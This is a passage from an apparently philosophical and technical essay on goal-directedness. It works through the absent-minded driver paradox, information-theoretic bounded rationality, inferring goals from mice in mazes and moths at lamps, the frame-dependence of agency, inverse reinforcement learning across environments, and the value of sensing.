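An agent can also have too little memory. In *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) describe a driver in a bar planning his way home. To get home, he has to leave the motorway at the second exit, which is worth 4. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and if he passes both, he spends the night at a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and when he reaches one he cannot remember whether he has already passed the other.

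He cannot plan to continue at the first exit and turn at the second, because he won't know which is which. If he always turns, he gets 0, and if he always continues, he gets 1. But he can do better by leaving it to chance at each exit. If he continues with probability p, he gets home with probability p(1 − p) and ends up at the motel with probability p². His expected utility is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

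The slope of this curve is 4 − 6p, so the curve peaks at p = 2/3, where its value is 8/3 − 4/3 = 4/3.

Normally, randomising cannot beat the best fixed policy. If the driver tossed a coin once in the bar and followed the result all night, his expected payoff would be only the average of 0 and 1. Randomising again at each exit helps because he sometimes continues at one exit and turns at the next, which neither of his fixed policies lets him do. Piccione and Rubinstein credit J. R. Isbell with proving in 1957 that randomising can be strictly better only for someone with this kind of absent-mindedness, who may face the same situation twice without knowing it.

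A driver who could count to two would always get home and score 4. Our driver does badly by comparison, but nobody with his memory could do better. The same limit can affect an organisation whose members share a goal but cannot tell one another what they have already done.

### Why the driver's beliefs do not update in the usual way

The driver may want to change his plan when he reaches an exit. Over many journeys, he would reach the first exit every time and the second on two journeys out of three, so 1 / (1 + 2/3) = 0.6 of his arrivals would be at the first. Suppose that he uses these odds to choose p again, and assumes that he will follow the new p from then on. His expected utility is now

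0.6 × (4p − 3p²) + 0.4 × (4 − 3p)

which is highest at p = 1/3. He wants to turn more often than he planned, although his wishes are the same and he always knew that he would reach an exit. In *The Forgetful Passenger* (1997), Aumann, Hart and Perry observe that absent-mindedness can change probabilities even when no new information arrives.

In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry deny that this is a paradox. They argue that the considerations at the bar and on the road differ but are consistent. The driver, they say, can decide only what to do at the exit where he is, and must take his behaviour at the other one as given. If he continues there with probability 2/3, turning now is worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, where 0.4 is the probability that he is at the second exit. Continuing now is worth 2 at the first exit and 1 at the second, or 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6. Since the two options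 are worth the same, he has no reason to abandon his plan. *Bargaining with Absentmindedness* (2025) finds the same agreement between planning and acting in a model of negotiation with a forgetful respondent.

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, review the replies to their example and find that most lead back to the original plan. In one approach that does not, the driver assumes that he will also follow the policy he chooses now at any later exit. The only stable policy is then to turn with probability 5/9, which has an expected payoff of about 1.19 when evaluated from the bar. Piccione and Rubinstein were not convinced that a driver must treat his later behaviour as fixed when he will face identical circumstances.

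An observer who attributes beliefs to the driver faces a problem related to the dispute over how he should reason. McGregor and colleagues study a version with endless exits, in which the driver succeeds only if he turns at the second. His chance of success is p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1/2. We can therefore say that he wants to turn at the second exit and has correct beliefs about the road.

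Now suppose the driver continues past the first exit. Under the usual rule, value-laden filtering, we update the beliefs we attribute to him to reflect what he did and the fact that he has not yet succeeded, and his policy should be the best one for the new situation. The next exit is now the right one, so someone who nearly always turned would nearly always succeed. But the driver still turns only half the time, so his behaviour no longer fits the updated belief together with the original goal.

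The rule fails because its proof assumes that a system could follow its old policy up to some point and then switch to a better one. The driver can't do this, because he would have to remember that he had passed an exit. McGregor and colleagues give a second example, in which a machine must perform a special action at the start and afterwards copy whichever of n signals it last received. With n memory states, it cannot do both perfectly. Its best policy uses one state for both the special action and one of the signals, which it then fails to copy. Once the start is over, a machine that hardly ever performed the special action would do better, so the rule fails even though the best policy is deterministic. We can attribute the whole task to an agent with limited memory, but we cannot always expect the beliefs we attribute to it to change as if it remembered everything.

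### Paying to depart from a default

Bounded optimality requires us to know which programs a machine can run. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) describes an agent's limits more abstractly. The agent has too many options to examine them all, so it draws options at random, favouring those its prior knowledge suggests, and accepts each with a probability that depends on the option's utility. In a simulation with a million options, a more selective agent found better ones, but each further improvement took more searching.

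Gottwald and Braun (2018), in *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints*, state the trade-off exactly. The agent starts with a default policy q, which is what it would do without considering its situation. It then chooses a policy P that maximises

expected utility − (1/β) × Σ P(a) log(P(a) / q(a))

where the sum measures how far P departs from the default, and 1/β is the price of departing. The solution is

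P(a) = q(a) exp(β × U(a)) / Σ q(b) exp(β × U(b))

so the probability of each action is proportional to its default probability times exp(βU). When β is 0, departing is too expensive and the agent follows its default. As β goes to infinity, departing becomes free and the agent takes the best action, provided that its default gives that action some chance. If the default treats all actions alike, we get the soft-optimal policies that MacDermott and colleagues use for measurement.

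With an even default and β = 1.73, the best policy for our mouse is to follow the smell four times in five. This gives it 0.74 from the cheese, minus a penalty of 0.11, for a net 0.63. Following the smell every time gives it 0.9, minus a penalty of 0.4, for a net 0.5, which is no more than it would get by tossing a coin. On this account the careless mouse makes no mistake, because greater care would add more to the penalty than to the gain from the cheese.

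The default can also explain errors that mostly go in one direction. Suppose a mouse has a habit of going left nine times in ten.

| β | Goes left when the smell is on the left | Goes right when the smell is on the right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Infinity | 1 | 1 |

At β = 2, the mouse almost always chooses correctly when its habit is right, and usually chooses wrongly when its habit is wrong. Random slips at a single rate would not produce this difference.

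The theory's weak point is its measure of effort. Gottwald and Braun use the departure from the default as a stand-in for any resource. But a chess player whose default gives 32 legal moves equal probability departs from it by at most five bits, whether the best move is obvious or takes a year to find. The search procedure of Ortega and colleagues has a similar weakness, because they assume for simplicity that every option takes the same amount of computation to evaluate, while in chess most of the difficulty is in evaluating the moves.

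If we can choose the default freely, we can also fit the theory to any behaviour by using the observed policy as the default and setting β to 0. Gottwald and Braun limit this freedom by requiring the best default, which is the agent's average behaviour across situations. In our symmetrical maze, that rules out "go against the smell" as a default, because the default cannot depend on the smell.

### When every failure has an excuse

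If we allow any shortfall from optimal behaviour, any behaviour counts as the poor pursuit of any goal. Suppose someone claims that a mouse that always goes left wants the cheese. When it finds none, they can call that bad luck. If this happens too often, they can say that the mouse wrongly believes the cheese is on the left, that it has no memory of the smell, or that it means to go right and always slips. By the same reasoning, a stone at the bottom of a hill may be trying to reach the top and failing.

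This is worse than the problem with the as-if theory. If the excuses for suboptimal behaviour are unlimited, even a precise claim about goals and beliefs is compatible with every policy, whereas under the as-if theory such a claim excluded most policies.

One answer is to require the policy to be the best within a stated class. McGregor and colleagues define optimality this way. Bounded optimality is the special case where the class contains every policy the machine can carry out. The absent-minded driver meets the requirement if he continues with probability 2/3, but not if he continues with probability 0.9. The mouse that always goes left doesn't meet it if it can smell, remember and turn either way.

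This only works if we have independent evidence about the class. If we say that the mouse can only go left, going left is trivially its best policy. We also have to fix the goal beforehand. A forgetful driver who continues at each exit with probability p = 4/5 is doing the best he can if he lives at the fifth exit and no other destination is worth anything to him, because p⁴(1 − p) is highest at that value. Requiring optimality is also too strict for agents that are merely good, like the second-best chess program.

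It is easier to ask whether the agent beats a baseline, such as choosing at random. The careless mouse does, scoring 0.74 against 0.5, and we don't need to know why it makes mistakes. The mouse that always goes left only matches the baseline. A mouse can also beat the baseline by luck, so we need to observe enough visits. In ten visits, a mouse that chooses at random has about a 5% chance of choosing the arm with the cheese at least eight times.

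But beating a baseline is a poor test of goal-directedness when the agent's limits are severe, because an agent can pursue a goal without succeeding at it. A forgetful driver who tosses a fair coin at each exit gets 1.25 on average, which is less than 0.09 below the best such a driver can do. If a driver cannot randomise, his best option is always to continue, which gets only 1. The mouse that has the smell backwards also does far worse than chance, although it chooses the best turn by its own beliefs.

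The predictive view allows any explanation for why behaviour falls short of a goal, but penalises explanations that predict the behaviour poorly. If we claim that a mouse follows the smell except for random errors one time in five, the penalty is log₂(1/0.8) = 0.32 bits for each turn towards the smell and log₂(1/0.2) = 2.32 bits for each turn away from it, compared with 1 bit per turn if we treat each turn as a coin toss.

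| Errors in ten visits | Charge for "follows the smell, with errors" | Compared with tossing a coin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 bits | saves 6.8 |
| 2 | 7.2 bits | saves 2.8 |
| 3 | 9.2 bits | saves 0.8 |
| 4 | 11.2 bits | loses 1.2 |
| 5 | 13.2 bits | loses 3.2 |

We could avoid the large penalty for errors by claiming that the mouse goes wrong half the time, but then we would predict its choices no better than by flipping a coin.

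We can also penalise false beliefs and habits by the number of bits it takes to describe them. "It has the smell backwards" takes few bits and explains hundreds of turns, so it soon saves more bits than it adds. A new false belief for each turn takes about as many bits as a list of the turns. This is the best general answer to the objection, because it lets us allow for all four kinds of shortfall while still penalising each one. As with any description length, the size of the penalty depends on the language we use.

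Knowing an agent's limits can reduce the penalty for fitting, because we no longer have to fit an error rate to its behaviour. If we know that the driver is forgetful and what each destination is worth to him, we can calculate that he should continue two times in three. If the motel is worth m to him instead of 1, continuing with probability p at each exit gives him an expected utility of 4p(1 − p) + mp², and for m up to 2 the best p is 2/(4 − m). He should continue half the time if the motel is worth nothing to him, and every time if it is worth 2. If he continues two times in three whatever the motel is worth to him, forgetfulness doesn't explain his behaviour.

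## Why the same behaviour can be goal-directed in one environment and not in another

Suppose a mouse always follows the smell of cheese, and we put it in four mazes. It finds cheese nine times in ten in one maze and once in ten in another. In the other two, where it turns does not affect how much it can expect to eat. Whether following the smell is goal-directed in all four mazes depends partly on which view of goal-directedness we take, and on whether we judge the mouse's turns by the maze it is in or the maze it believes it is in.

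### One mouse in four mazes

In three of the mazes, only one arm holds cheese, and the smell comes from that arm 90%, 50% or 10% of the time, depending on the maze. In the fourth maze, both arms hold cheese, so the mouse finds cheese whatever it does. Finding cheese has utility 1, as before.

| Maze | Expected utility of following the smell | Expected utility of going against it | Optimal for some goal and belief? | Would it change if its consequences changed? | Goal-directedness towards cheese (MEG) |
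|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smell right 90% of the time | 0.9 | 0.1 | Yes | If the mouse can learn | 1 bit |
| Smell right 50% of the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes | If the mouse can learn | 0 |
| Smell right 10% of the time | 0.1 | 0.9 | Yes | Not if it still follows after many visits | 1 bit, or −1 with the optional sign |
| Cheese in both arms | 1 | 1 | Yes | If the mouse can learn | 0 |

On the as-if view, the mouse's behaviour counts as goal-directed in every maze, because the theory does not take the actual maze into account. We can always explain the mouse's turns by saying that it wants the cheese and believes that the smell is right nine times in ten. This belief is true only in the first maze, but it explains the turns just as well when it is false.

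The causal test compares a mouse's behaviour across different mazes, so a learning mouse passes and a reflex mouse fails whichever maze they are in. We can eventually tell which kind of mouse we have only in the maze with the reversed smell, because a learning mouse will stop following the smell there. If the smell is uninformative or both arms hold cheese, a learning mouse can keep following the smell, since it has nothing to gain by changing.

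Even a mouse that can learn will still follow the reversed smell on its first visit. Kenton and colleagues allow for this by distinguishing changes made before an agent settles on its policy from changes made afterwards. An agent cannot adapt to the later changes, even if its policy is no longer rational, so failing to adapt to them does not mean it isn't an agent.

Only on the predictive view does the result vary from maze to maze. If the smell is right with probability r, following it has expected utility r and going against it has 1 − r. A soft-optimal policy therefore follows the smell with odds of

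exp((2r − 1)β) to 1

When r is 0.9, we can make β so large that the policy almost always follows the smell. This predicts the mouse's turns almost perfectly, for a score of 1 bit. When r is 0.5, the exponent is 0 whatever β is, so we can only predict a coin toss and the score is 0. The same happens when both arms hold cheese. With the uninformative smell, each turn still determines whether the mouse eats, but the mouse can't tell which turn is better.

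The mouse scores the full bit as long as the smell is right more than half the time, even at 51%, where following it gains only 0.02 in expected utility. We just need a larger β, about 230 instead of 5.7, to predict that the mouse will follow the smell 99% of the time. Limiting β would make the score fall gradually as the smell becomes less reliable. With a limit of 5, the mouse would score 0.97 bits when the smell is right 90% of the time and 0.07 bits at 51%. But doubling the utility of cheese would then change the score, which MacDermott and colleagues designed the measure to avoid.

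A mouse that follows the reversed smell also scores the full bit, because MEG is as high for a uniquely worst policy as for a uniquely best one. If MEG is given its optional sign, this mouse scores −1 for seeking cheese and +1 for avoiding it. An observer would therefore conclude that the mouse seeks cheese in one maze and avoids it in the other, although only the smell has changed.

Some goals score the same in every maze. A utility function that rewards entering the arm the smell comes from gets the full bit in all four, because the mouse can always enter that arm and always does.

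### The actual maze and the believed maze

Suppose the mouse has lived for months in the maze with the accurate smell, and one night the experimenter puts cheese in both arms. In the morning the mouse follows the smell to the left arm, as usual. If we judge the turn by the actual maze, it was goal-directed yesterday and is not today, although nothing about the mouse has changed. The turn is still goal-directed if we judge it by the maze the mouse believes it is in, because the mouse turned left to get the cheese, wrongly thinking that the direction mattered.

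The second reading fits how we talk about people. Suppose a woman runs to the station to catch a train, not knowing it has been cancelled. We would still say she is running to catch the train, and we can call her running a mistake only because it has that purpose. This reading also fits the definition of goal-directed behaviour as behaviour chosen for its *expected* consequences, since she still expects to catch the train.

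We can't ask the mouse what it believes, as we can the woman. If we may always attribute a false belief, we can credit the mouse with the same purpose however the world changes. Someone could claim that it wants the cheese and trusts the smell even after it has followed a reversed smell a thousand times. By contrast, anyone can inspect the actual maze.

We can limit this freedom by attributing only beliefs that are reasonable given the mouse's experience. Suppose the mouse starts by thinking there is one chance in a thousand that the smell has reversed. Each time it follows the smell and finds no cheese, this multiplies the odds of a reversal by nine, and each time it finds cheese, this divides them by nine. Once its misses outnumber its successes by four, the odds are 6,561 to 999 in favour of a reversal, and it should start going against the smell. If it is still following the smell after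 a thousand visits, it either cannot learn or wants something other than cheese.

This doesn't work when both arms hold cheese. The mouse finds cheese every time it follows the smell, so its experience supports its belief better than before. It would have to go against the smell to discover its mistake, and it has no reason to do so. On the second reading, it could keep turning left indefinitely "to get the cheese".

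I think the second reading is better if we want to know what the behaviour is *for*, provided we have some evidence about the beliefs. The first is better if we want to know what the behaviour will achieve. For example, someone guarding a larder needs to know whether following smells will lead the mouse to the cheese, not whether the mouse believes it will.

### Moths and lamps

Moths are a good test case for these readings because electric lamps recently changed their environment and their behaviour near lamps seems to do them no good.

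Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, ask why animals want things like food, when only surviving descendants matter to natural selection. Their answer is that evolution cannot easily give an animal accurate knowledge of what leads to what. In their model, an animal can accept or reject an option, such as a chance to eat. It succeeds, for example by living long enough to reproduce, with probability p if it accepts and q if it rejects. It should therefore accept if p − q is positive, but it has only an estimate δ of this difference. If success has utility 1 and accepting has an additional utility y of its own, the animal accepts when

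y + δ > 0

Samuelson and Swinkels prove that y should be 0 if the animal processes its information flawlessly, and generally should not be 0 otherwise. Suppose an animal always underestimates the benefit of eating by 0.1. If eating really raises its chances by 0.05, its estimate is −0.05 and it wrongly refuses to eat. Adding y = 0.1 corrects the estimate to 0.05, so the animal eats whenever it should. But if its environment changes so that it starts to overestimate the benefit of eating, the same y will make its decisions worse.

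Moths, which they mention in a footnote, seem to have a utility for "flying toward the light", presumably because they cannot assess the benefits of the contact with other moths that this brings. If so, a moth at a lamp is getting what it wants, whether we judge by the actual environment or by the one the moth believes it is in. The two readings disagree if we say instead that the moth wants to meet other moths. Judged by the actual environment, flying to light stops being directed at this goal wherever it no longer helps moths to meet. It is still directed at the goal when judged by the believed environment, because the moth wrongly expects to find other moths at the lamp.

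However, moths do not seem to fly towards lamps. Fabian, Sondhi and colleagues (2024), in *Why flying insects gather at artificial light*, filmed insects near lamps in the field and tracked their flight in three dimensions in the laboratory. The moths and dragonflies they tracked mostly flew at right angles to the lamp, with their backs tilted towards it. At night the sky is normally the brightest thing an insect can see, so keeping its back to the light keeps it the right way up. Near a lamp, the same response makes it circle, stall in a steep climb, or turn upside down and dive to the ground.

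Fabian and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the light. Insects flew normally beneath a white sheet stretched overhead and lit by a lamp, but flipped over and crashed when the lit sheet was on the ground. The researchers also switched between two lamps while insects were circling. In 25 of the 37 trials in which an insect moved to the new lamp, it reversed its direction of circling. An insect using the lamp as a compass, in place of the moon, should have kept the lamp on the same side of its body. Some species, such as oleander hawkmoths, were not affected in the laboratory, and the experiments did not test whether lamps attract insects from far away.

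As with the mouse, the response stays the same while the environment changes. Turning its back to the light keeps the insect upright under the night sky but reliably turns it upside down above a lamp. It is more sensible to say that the insect acts as if the brightest direction were up than to judge the response by the actual environment and use the signed score, which would force us to conclude that an insect above a lamp is trying to fly upside down. The false belief about which way is up explains the circling and the crashes as well as the normal flight under the overhead sheet. But "it turns its back to the light" is just as short as the explanation using a false belief and explains the same things, so we don't need to mention goals or beliefs to predict what the insect will do.

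A moth's flight to light might still count as goal-directed on the causal view if we include the process that produced it. Florian Altermatt and Dieter Ebert collected spindle ermine caterpillars from five brightly lit urban areas and six dark rural ones, and raised them under the same conditions. The urban moths had a 30% weaker tendency to fly to light. In *Evolutionary change in flight-to-light response in urban moths* (2024), Van de Schoot, Merckx and colleagues measured the same specimens and found that the urban moths had slightly smaller wings, and that smaller-winged moths were less likely to end up at the lamp.

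This suggests that the moths evolved in response to the changed consequences of flying near lights, but other explanations are possible. Van de Schoot and colleagues point out that moths may also benefit from flying less when their food plants grow in scattered patches, as they do in cities. The caterpillars' early environment or their mothers' condition may also have had an effect. If urban moths reach fewer lamps because they fly less, their response to light may not have changed.

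### Choosing a frame of reference

So far we have changed the mouse's environment, but we could instead change how we describe the mouse. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that we can judge whether a system has agency only relative to a reference frame, which is a set of choices about how to describe the system. They start from a definition of agency that requires four properties, and argue that each property depends on such a choice.

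One property is individuality, meaning that a boundary separates the system from its surroundings. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick. If she uses it to explore a dark room, we might count the stick as part of her, but if she is examining the stick, we would not. Where we draw the boundary can also affect technical results, such as which policy is optimal.

A system must also be the source of its own actions. A bird flapping its wings meets this condition, but a wall knocked down by a wrecking ball does not. Abel and colleagues cite a causal procedure that Kenton and colleagues use to identify agents. Whether we identify an agent this way can depend on which variables we include.

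The system must also have a goal. We could say that a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees has the goal of doing so, and that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. To exclude such goals, we need a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful, such as Dennett's test of whether it is useful to attribute them to the system.

The last property is adaptivity, which means that the system adjusts its behaviour to its inputs. A mouse that follows the smell is adaptive in this sense because it turns left or right depending on the smell. But it is not adaptive if we require the rule itself to change, because it always responds to the same smell in the same way.

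Abel and colleagues call their argument purely philosophical. They haven't defined reference frames mathematically or proved their main claim, and they leave open how to choose a good frame. They also call these choices arbitrary, but their examples support only the weaker conclusion that we need a frame to judge agency. The verdict might still be the same in every reasonable frame, for example that a person is an agent and a rock is not.

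The score depends separately on the environment and on the frame, which is our choice of boundary and goal. If we fix the boundary at the mouse's skin and consider only the goal of finding cheese, the score falls from 1 bit to 0 when the experimenter puts cheese in both arms. It also falls from 1 bit to 0 if we leave the maze unchanged but consider a goal about rain instead of cheese.

But moving the agent's boundary changes what counts as its environment, as when we treat a mouse's slipping feet as part of its surroundings. And if we judge the mouse's behaviour by the environment it believes it is in, someone has to say what that environment is. McGregor and colleagues leave this to the theorist, so in their theory the relevant environment is part of the frame.

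### Capacities that circumstances block

Neither kind of dependence by itself stops agency from being an objective feature of a system. Some people resist both because they think agency belongs to the system itself. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that Abel and colleagues make agency a property of perspective and therefore no longer objective. But the speed of a train also depends on a frame of reference, and passengers who disagree about whether the train is moving can agree on its speed relative to the platform.

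Their positive argument is stronger. They distinguish agency, the capacity to act, from behaviour, which may or may not show that capacity. The best poker player at the table can lose because of bad cards, but would probably have won with different ones. A brain keeps its capacity for agency when the body cannot carry out the intended action. Similarly, a mouse could keep its capacity to pursue cheese in a maze where its choices make no difference.

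We can partly resolve the disagreement over the four mazes by distinguishing the capacity for agency from the opportunity to exercise it. We can say that a learning mouse is an agent in all four mazes but can exercise its agency with respect to cheese in only some of them. MEG is then a poor measure of the mouse's capacity for agency, but a reasonable measure of the evidence a particular maze provides about that capacity.

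When we say that a mouse has a capacity, we have to say what it is a capacity for and in which circumstances. A mouse that follows the smell of cheese will find the cheese where the smell is accurate and miss it where the smell is reversed. If we call this a capacity to find cheese, we are treating accurate smells as normal. That is reasonable for a mouse that grew up with accurate smells, but the description still depends on which environment we choose.

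Kagan and colleagues try to identify the capacity from how a system processes information. They distinguish systems that only react to their inputs, systems that have memory but process their inputs by fixed rules, and systems that change their own rules as a result of their past activity. They argue that only systems of the third kind can be agents, though some of these may not be. A learning mouse therefore meets this condition in every maze, and a reflex mouse in none.

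This gives the same results for the two mice as the causal test, but a chess program that searches ahead by fixed rules and never learns would presumably fail, although it plays to win. It is also unclear when a rule has changed. We can describe a learning mouse as changing its rule after a run of failures, or as following one fixed rule that takes those failures into account. Abel and colleagues raised the same problem about adaptivity, so Kagan and colleagues need a frame too.

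### Finding the goal by changing the environment

The same behaviour can serve a goal in one environment and not in another, which makes goals harder to attribute but also helps us find them. If we watch a mouse only where the smell of cheese comes from the arm that contains it, we cannot tell whether the mouse wants the cheese or just likes entering the arm that smells of it. If we move the smell to the other arm and give the mouse time to learn, a mouse that wants the cheese will turn away from the smell, while one that likes entering the arm that smells of cheese will turn towards it.

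Amin and Singh (2016) give a similar example in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. An agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a place x. It may care only about x, or it may also care a little about a place y that lies on some of the shortest paths. By moving the walls, an experimenter can find out whether the agent goes to y at all, and how much closer y has to be before the agent prefers it to x.

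Amin and Singh distinguish ambiguities like this one, which further experiments can remove, from those that no experiment can remove. An agent that values every place equally could do anything, so no experiment can prove that the agent we are watching isn't indifferent. Experiments also can't determine the scale of the rewards, an ambiguity they regard as harmless, like the choice between dollars and cents.

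An experimenter who can build any environment can provably remove all the other ambiguity in a small number of experiments. She first finds the best and worst places by having the agent choose directly between pairs of places, with many pairs in each experiment. She then offers it a choice between staying in some other place and taking a gamble between the best and worst places.

Suppose cheese turns out to be best, with value 1, and an empty arm worst, with value 0. If a crumb is worth 0.4 to the mouse, it will accept a 50% chance of cheese in place of the crumb but refuse a 25% chance. It will also refuse 37.5% and accept 43.75%, so after four choices we know the crumb is worth between 0.375 and 0.4375. Each further choice halves the range. Because the experimenter can test all the places at once, about 21 experiments are enough to find the values of 100 places to within 0.01.

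This is a more practical version of von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries, but it depends on strong assumptions. The agent must behave optimally in every environment, so it must know how each one works. Its rewards must depend only on where it is and stay the same when the environment changes. The experimenter must also see its whole policy, not just a few of its choices. Amin and Singh also consider an experimenter who can only move the walls of a maze. She can choose each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible, but some ambiguity may remain even after she has tried every maze.

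Later work replaces exact optimality with soft-optimal choice, in which a mouse makes worse mistakes less often, so we can learn from its mistakes too. But according to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), however much behaviour we observe in a single environment, we can still move reward between earlier and later states without contradicting what we observe. For example, suppose a mouse gets no reward for the cheese, but 0.9 for turning towards the smell and 0.1 for turning away. In an environment where the smell leads to the cheese 90% of the time, this mouse behaves exactly like one that values the cheese, mistakes included. Its utility is of the kind Samuelson and Swinkels describe, which is attached to an action rather than its outcome.

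A second maze can separate the two. Suppose that finding cheese is worth c to a soft-optimal mouse, that turning towards the smell is worth t in itself, and that we know its rationality parameter β is 1. If the smell is right with probability r,

log odds of following the smell = c(2r − 1) + t

Where the smell is right 90% of the time, the log odds are 0.8c + t, which gives one equation with two unknowns. An environment where the smell is right 10% of the time gives a second equation, with log odds of −0.8c + t, so we can solve for c and t.

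| How often the mouse follows the smell when it is right 90% of the time | How often it follows when it is right 10% of the time | Value of cheese, c | Value of the turn, t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 1.73 | 0 |
| 80% | 50% | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| 80% | 80% | 0 | 1.39 |

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) report in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two environments are generally enough if they are sufficiently different. Accuracies of 90% and 89% would be a poor choice for our mouse, because the log odds would differ by only 0.02c and small measurement errors would hide the difference. The researchers' method first observes the agent in each available environment in turn, then chooses whichever environment should add the most information about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. In their experiments, it needed up to five times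 fewer demonstrations than other methods to learn an equally useful reward. The researchers assume that we know how random the agent's choices are (β). If we didn't, we could find only the ratio of c to t.

In some environments, we can learn nothing about a goal, however long we watch. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that one environment can leave more reward functions consistent with what we observe than another, so what we learn in the first may fail in the second. When both arms hold cheese, the log odds are just t, so we can learn about t from the mouse's turns, but not about c. If a soft-optimal mouse keeps following the smell where this gains it no extra cheese, it must value the turn itself, because otherwise it would turn at random. This inference fails for an exactly optimal mouse, which can make any choice among equally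 good options.

All these methods also assume that the agent knows which environment it is in. If a mouse hasn't noticed that the smell has reversed, it will follow the smell as often as before. We would then calculate that c is 0 and conclude that the mouse doesn't care about cheese, when in fact it has a false belief about the smell. We can't tell these explanations apart by varying the accuracy of the smell if the mouse never learns about the change.

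A different change might distinguish these two explanations. The experimenter could feed the mouse bitter cheese outside the maze, so that it learns that the cheese is unpleasant without learning anything new about the smell. If the mouse was following the smell to get the cheese, it should now avoid the arm where it expects cheese. If it just likes turning towards the smell, it should keep doing so.

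## Whether a goal-directed agent must sense its environment

The maze experiments all depend on the mouse noticing something, such as a smell, a taste or a change in where the cheese is. A mouse that notices nothing has a blind policy, meaning that its actions do not depend on any observation, so rearranging the maze cannot change what it does. If it always goes left because the cheese is usually there, it still seems to choose its turn for its expected utility, just as the smell-following mouse does, although some theorists hold that a system with a blind policy cannot be pursuing a goal.

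### Steering by feedback

The requirement that an agent sense its surroundings goes back to "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943). Rosenblueth and colleagues call behaviour active if the object supplies the energy, which excludes the motion of a thrown stone or a soaring bird. Active behaviour may be purposeful or random. They call purposeful behaviour teleological only if feedback from the goal corrects it. Some teleological behaviour is also predictive. A cat runs towards the place where a fleeing mouse is about to be, while an amoeba follows whatever it reacts to.

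The corrections work by negative feedback, in which the remaining distance from the goal controls what the system does next. Pickering writes that Wiener and Bigelow's anti-aircraft project failed but led Wiener to think of purpose in this way.

Very simple feedback is enough to guide a bacterium towards food. *E. coli* swims in fairly straight runs, separated by tumbles that point it in a random new direction. In chemotaxis, it tumbles less often while the concentration of an attractive chemical is rising, so its runs in good directions last longer. Suppose, to simplify, that a bacterium swims along a line at a constant speed, and that after each tumble it is equally likely to head towards the food or away from it. If runs towards the food last two seconds on average and runs away from it last one, the bacterium spends two-thirds of its time swimming towards the food and one-third swimming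 away. On average, it therefore approaches the food at a third of its swimming speed. A bacterium that could not sense the chemical could not make the good runs longer than the bad ones, so on average it would get no closer to the food.

Feedback can also increase an agent's errors. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a machine that follows a moving light but turns too far each time, so each correction is larger than the last and the machine misses the target. They compare it to a patient with damage to the cerebellum, whose hand swings more and more widely as he lifts a glass of water to his mouth.

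### Why success without sensing looks like luck

A system with a blind policy does the same thing, or acts at random with the same probabilities, whatever the world is like. If it succeeds, that seems to be because the world happened to suit it. For example, a mouse that always goes left does as well as one that follows the smell of the cheese if the cheese is on the left nine times in ten. But if the experimenter then puts the cheese on the right nine times in ten, the mouse that follows the smell still finds it on 90% of its visits, while the mouse that always goes left finds it on only 10%.

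The psychologist Michael Tomasello has a similar view. In a passage quoted in *The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency*, he writes that an agent controls its actions as the situation unfolds, rather than simply aiming and shooting at its goals.

However, the smell-following mouse also depends on the world staying as it is. If the experimenter reverses the smell, this mouse too finds cheese on only one visit in ten. Sensing lets a mouse cope with more kinds of maze, but every policy relies on something the mouse does not check. The argument therefore shows that a blind policy is fragile, but not that it has no goal.

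Rosenblueth and colleagues allow for purposeful behaviour without continuous feedback. In one of their examples, a snake strikes at a frog too fast for anything it sees after the strike begins to change the movement. In another, a machine is set to hit a luminous object although it is insensitive to light. Their general claim is only that "some signals from the goal are necessary at some time", and the snake received such a signal when it saw the frog before striking.

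### The value of sensing

We can calculate how much an agent gains by observing something before it acts. The value of sensing is the best expected utility it can get with the observation, minus the best it can get without:

value of sensing = Σ P(o) × max EU(a given o) − max EU(a)

where the sum runs over the possible observations o, and each maximum is over the available actions a. In our basic maze, where the cheese is equally likely to be in either arm, a mouse with a 90% reliable smell can get 0.9 and a mouse without it 0.5, so the smell is worth 0.4.

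Now suppose the cheese is in the left arm 80% of the time. A mouse that smells nothing can find it with probability 0.8 by always going left. A smell helps only if it can sometimes lead the mouse to go right.

| Reliability of the smell | Chance that the cheese is on the left when the smell comes from the right | Best policy | Expected utility | Value of sensing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.31 | follow the smell | 0.9 | 0.1 |
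| 70% | 0.63 | always go left | 0.8 | 0 |

A smell that is accurate 70% of the time can come from the right either because the cheese is on the left and the smell misleads (0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24) or because the cheese is on the right and the smell is accurate (0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14). Going left is still the better choice, so the smell doesn't help the mouse. In this maze, a smell helps only if it is accurate more than 80% of the time.

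The value of a test depends on the stakes as well as its reliability. Suppose someone finds a mushroom that is 80% likely to be edible. With the utilities used earlier (+1 for a meal, −1 for hunger and −100 for death), she should leave it alone. A perfect test for poison would be worth 1.6 to her, since she could eat the mushroom if it was safe. But a test that is right 90% of the time would be worth nothing, because a mushroom that passed it would still be a death cap about one time in 37, which is too great a risk to take for a meal.

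Observing cannot lower an agent's expected utility if it takes no time or energy and the agent knows how reliable its senses are, because the agent can ignore what it observes. A mouse that trusted the 70% smell completely would get 0.7, which is less than it would get without smelling anything. In practice, observing takes time and energy. If the time and energy needed for sniffing are worth more than 0.1 to the mouse, it should choose without sniffing, even if it wants the cheese and the 90% smell is available.

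### What feedback can add to control

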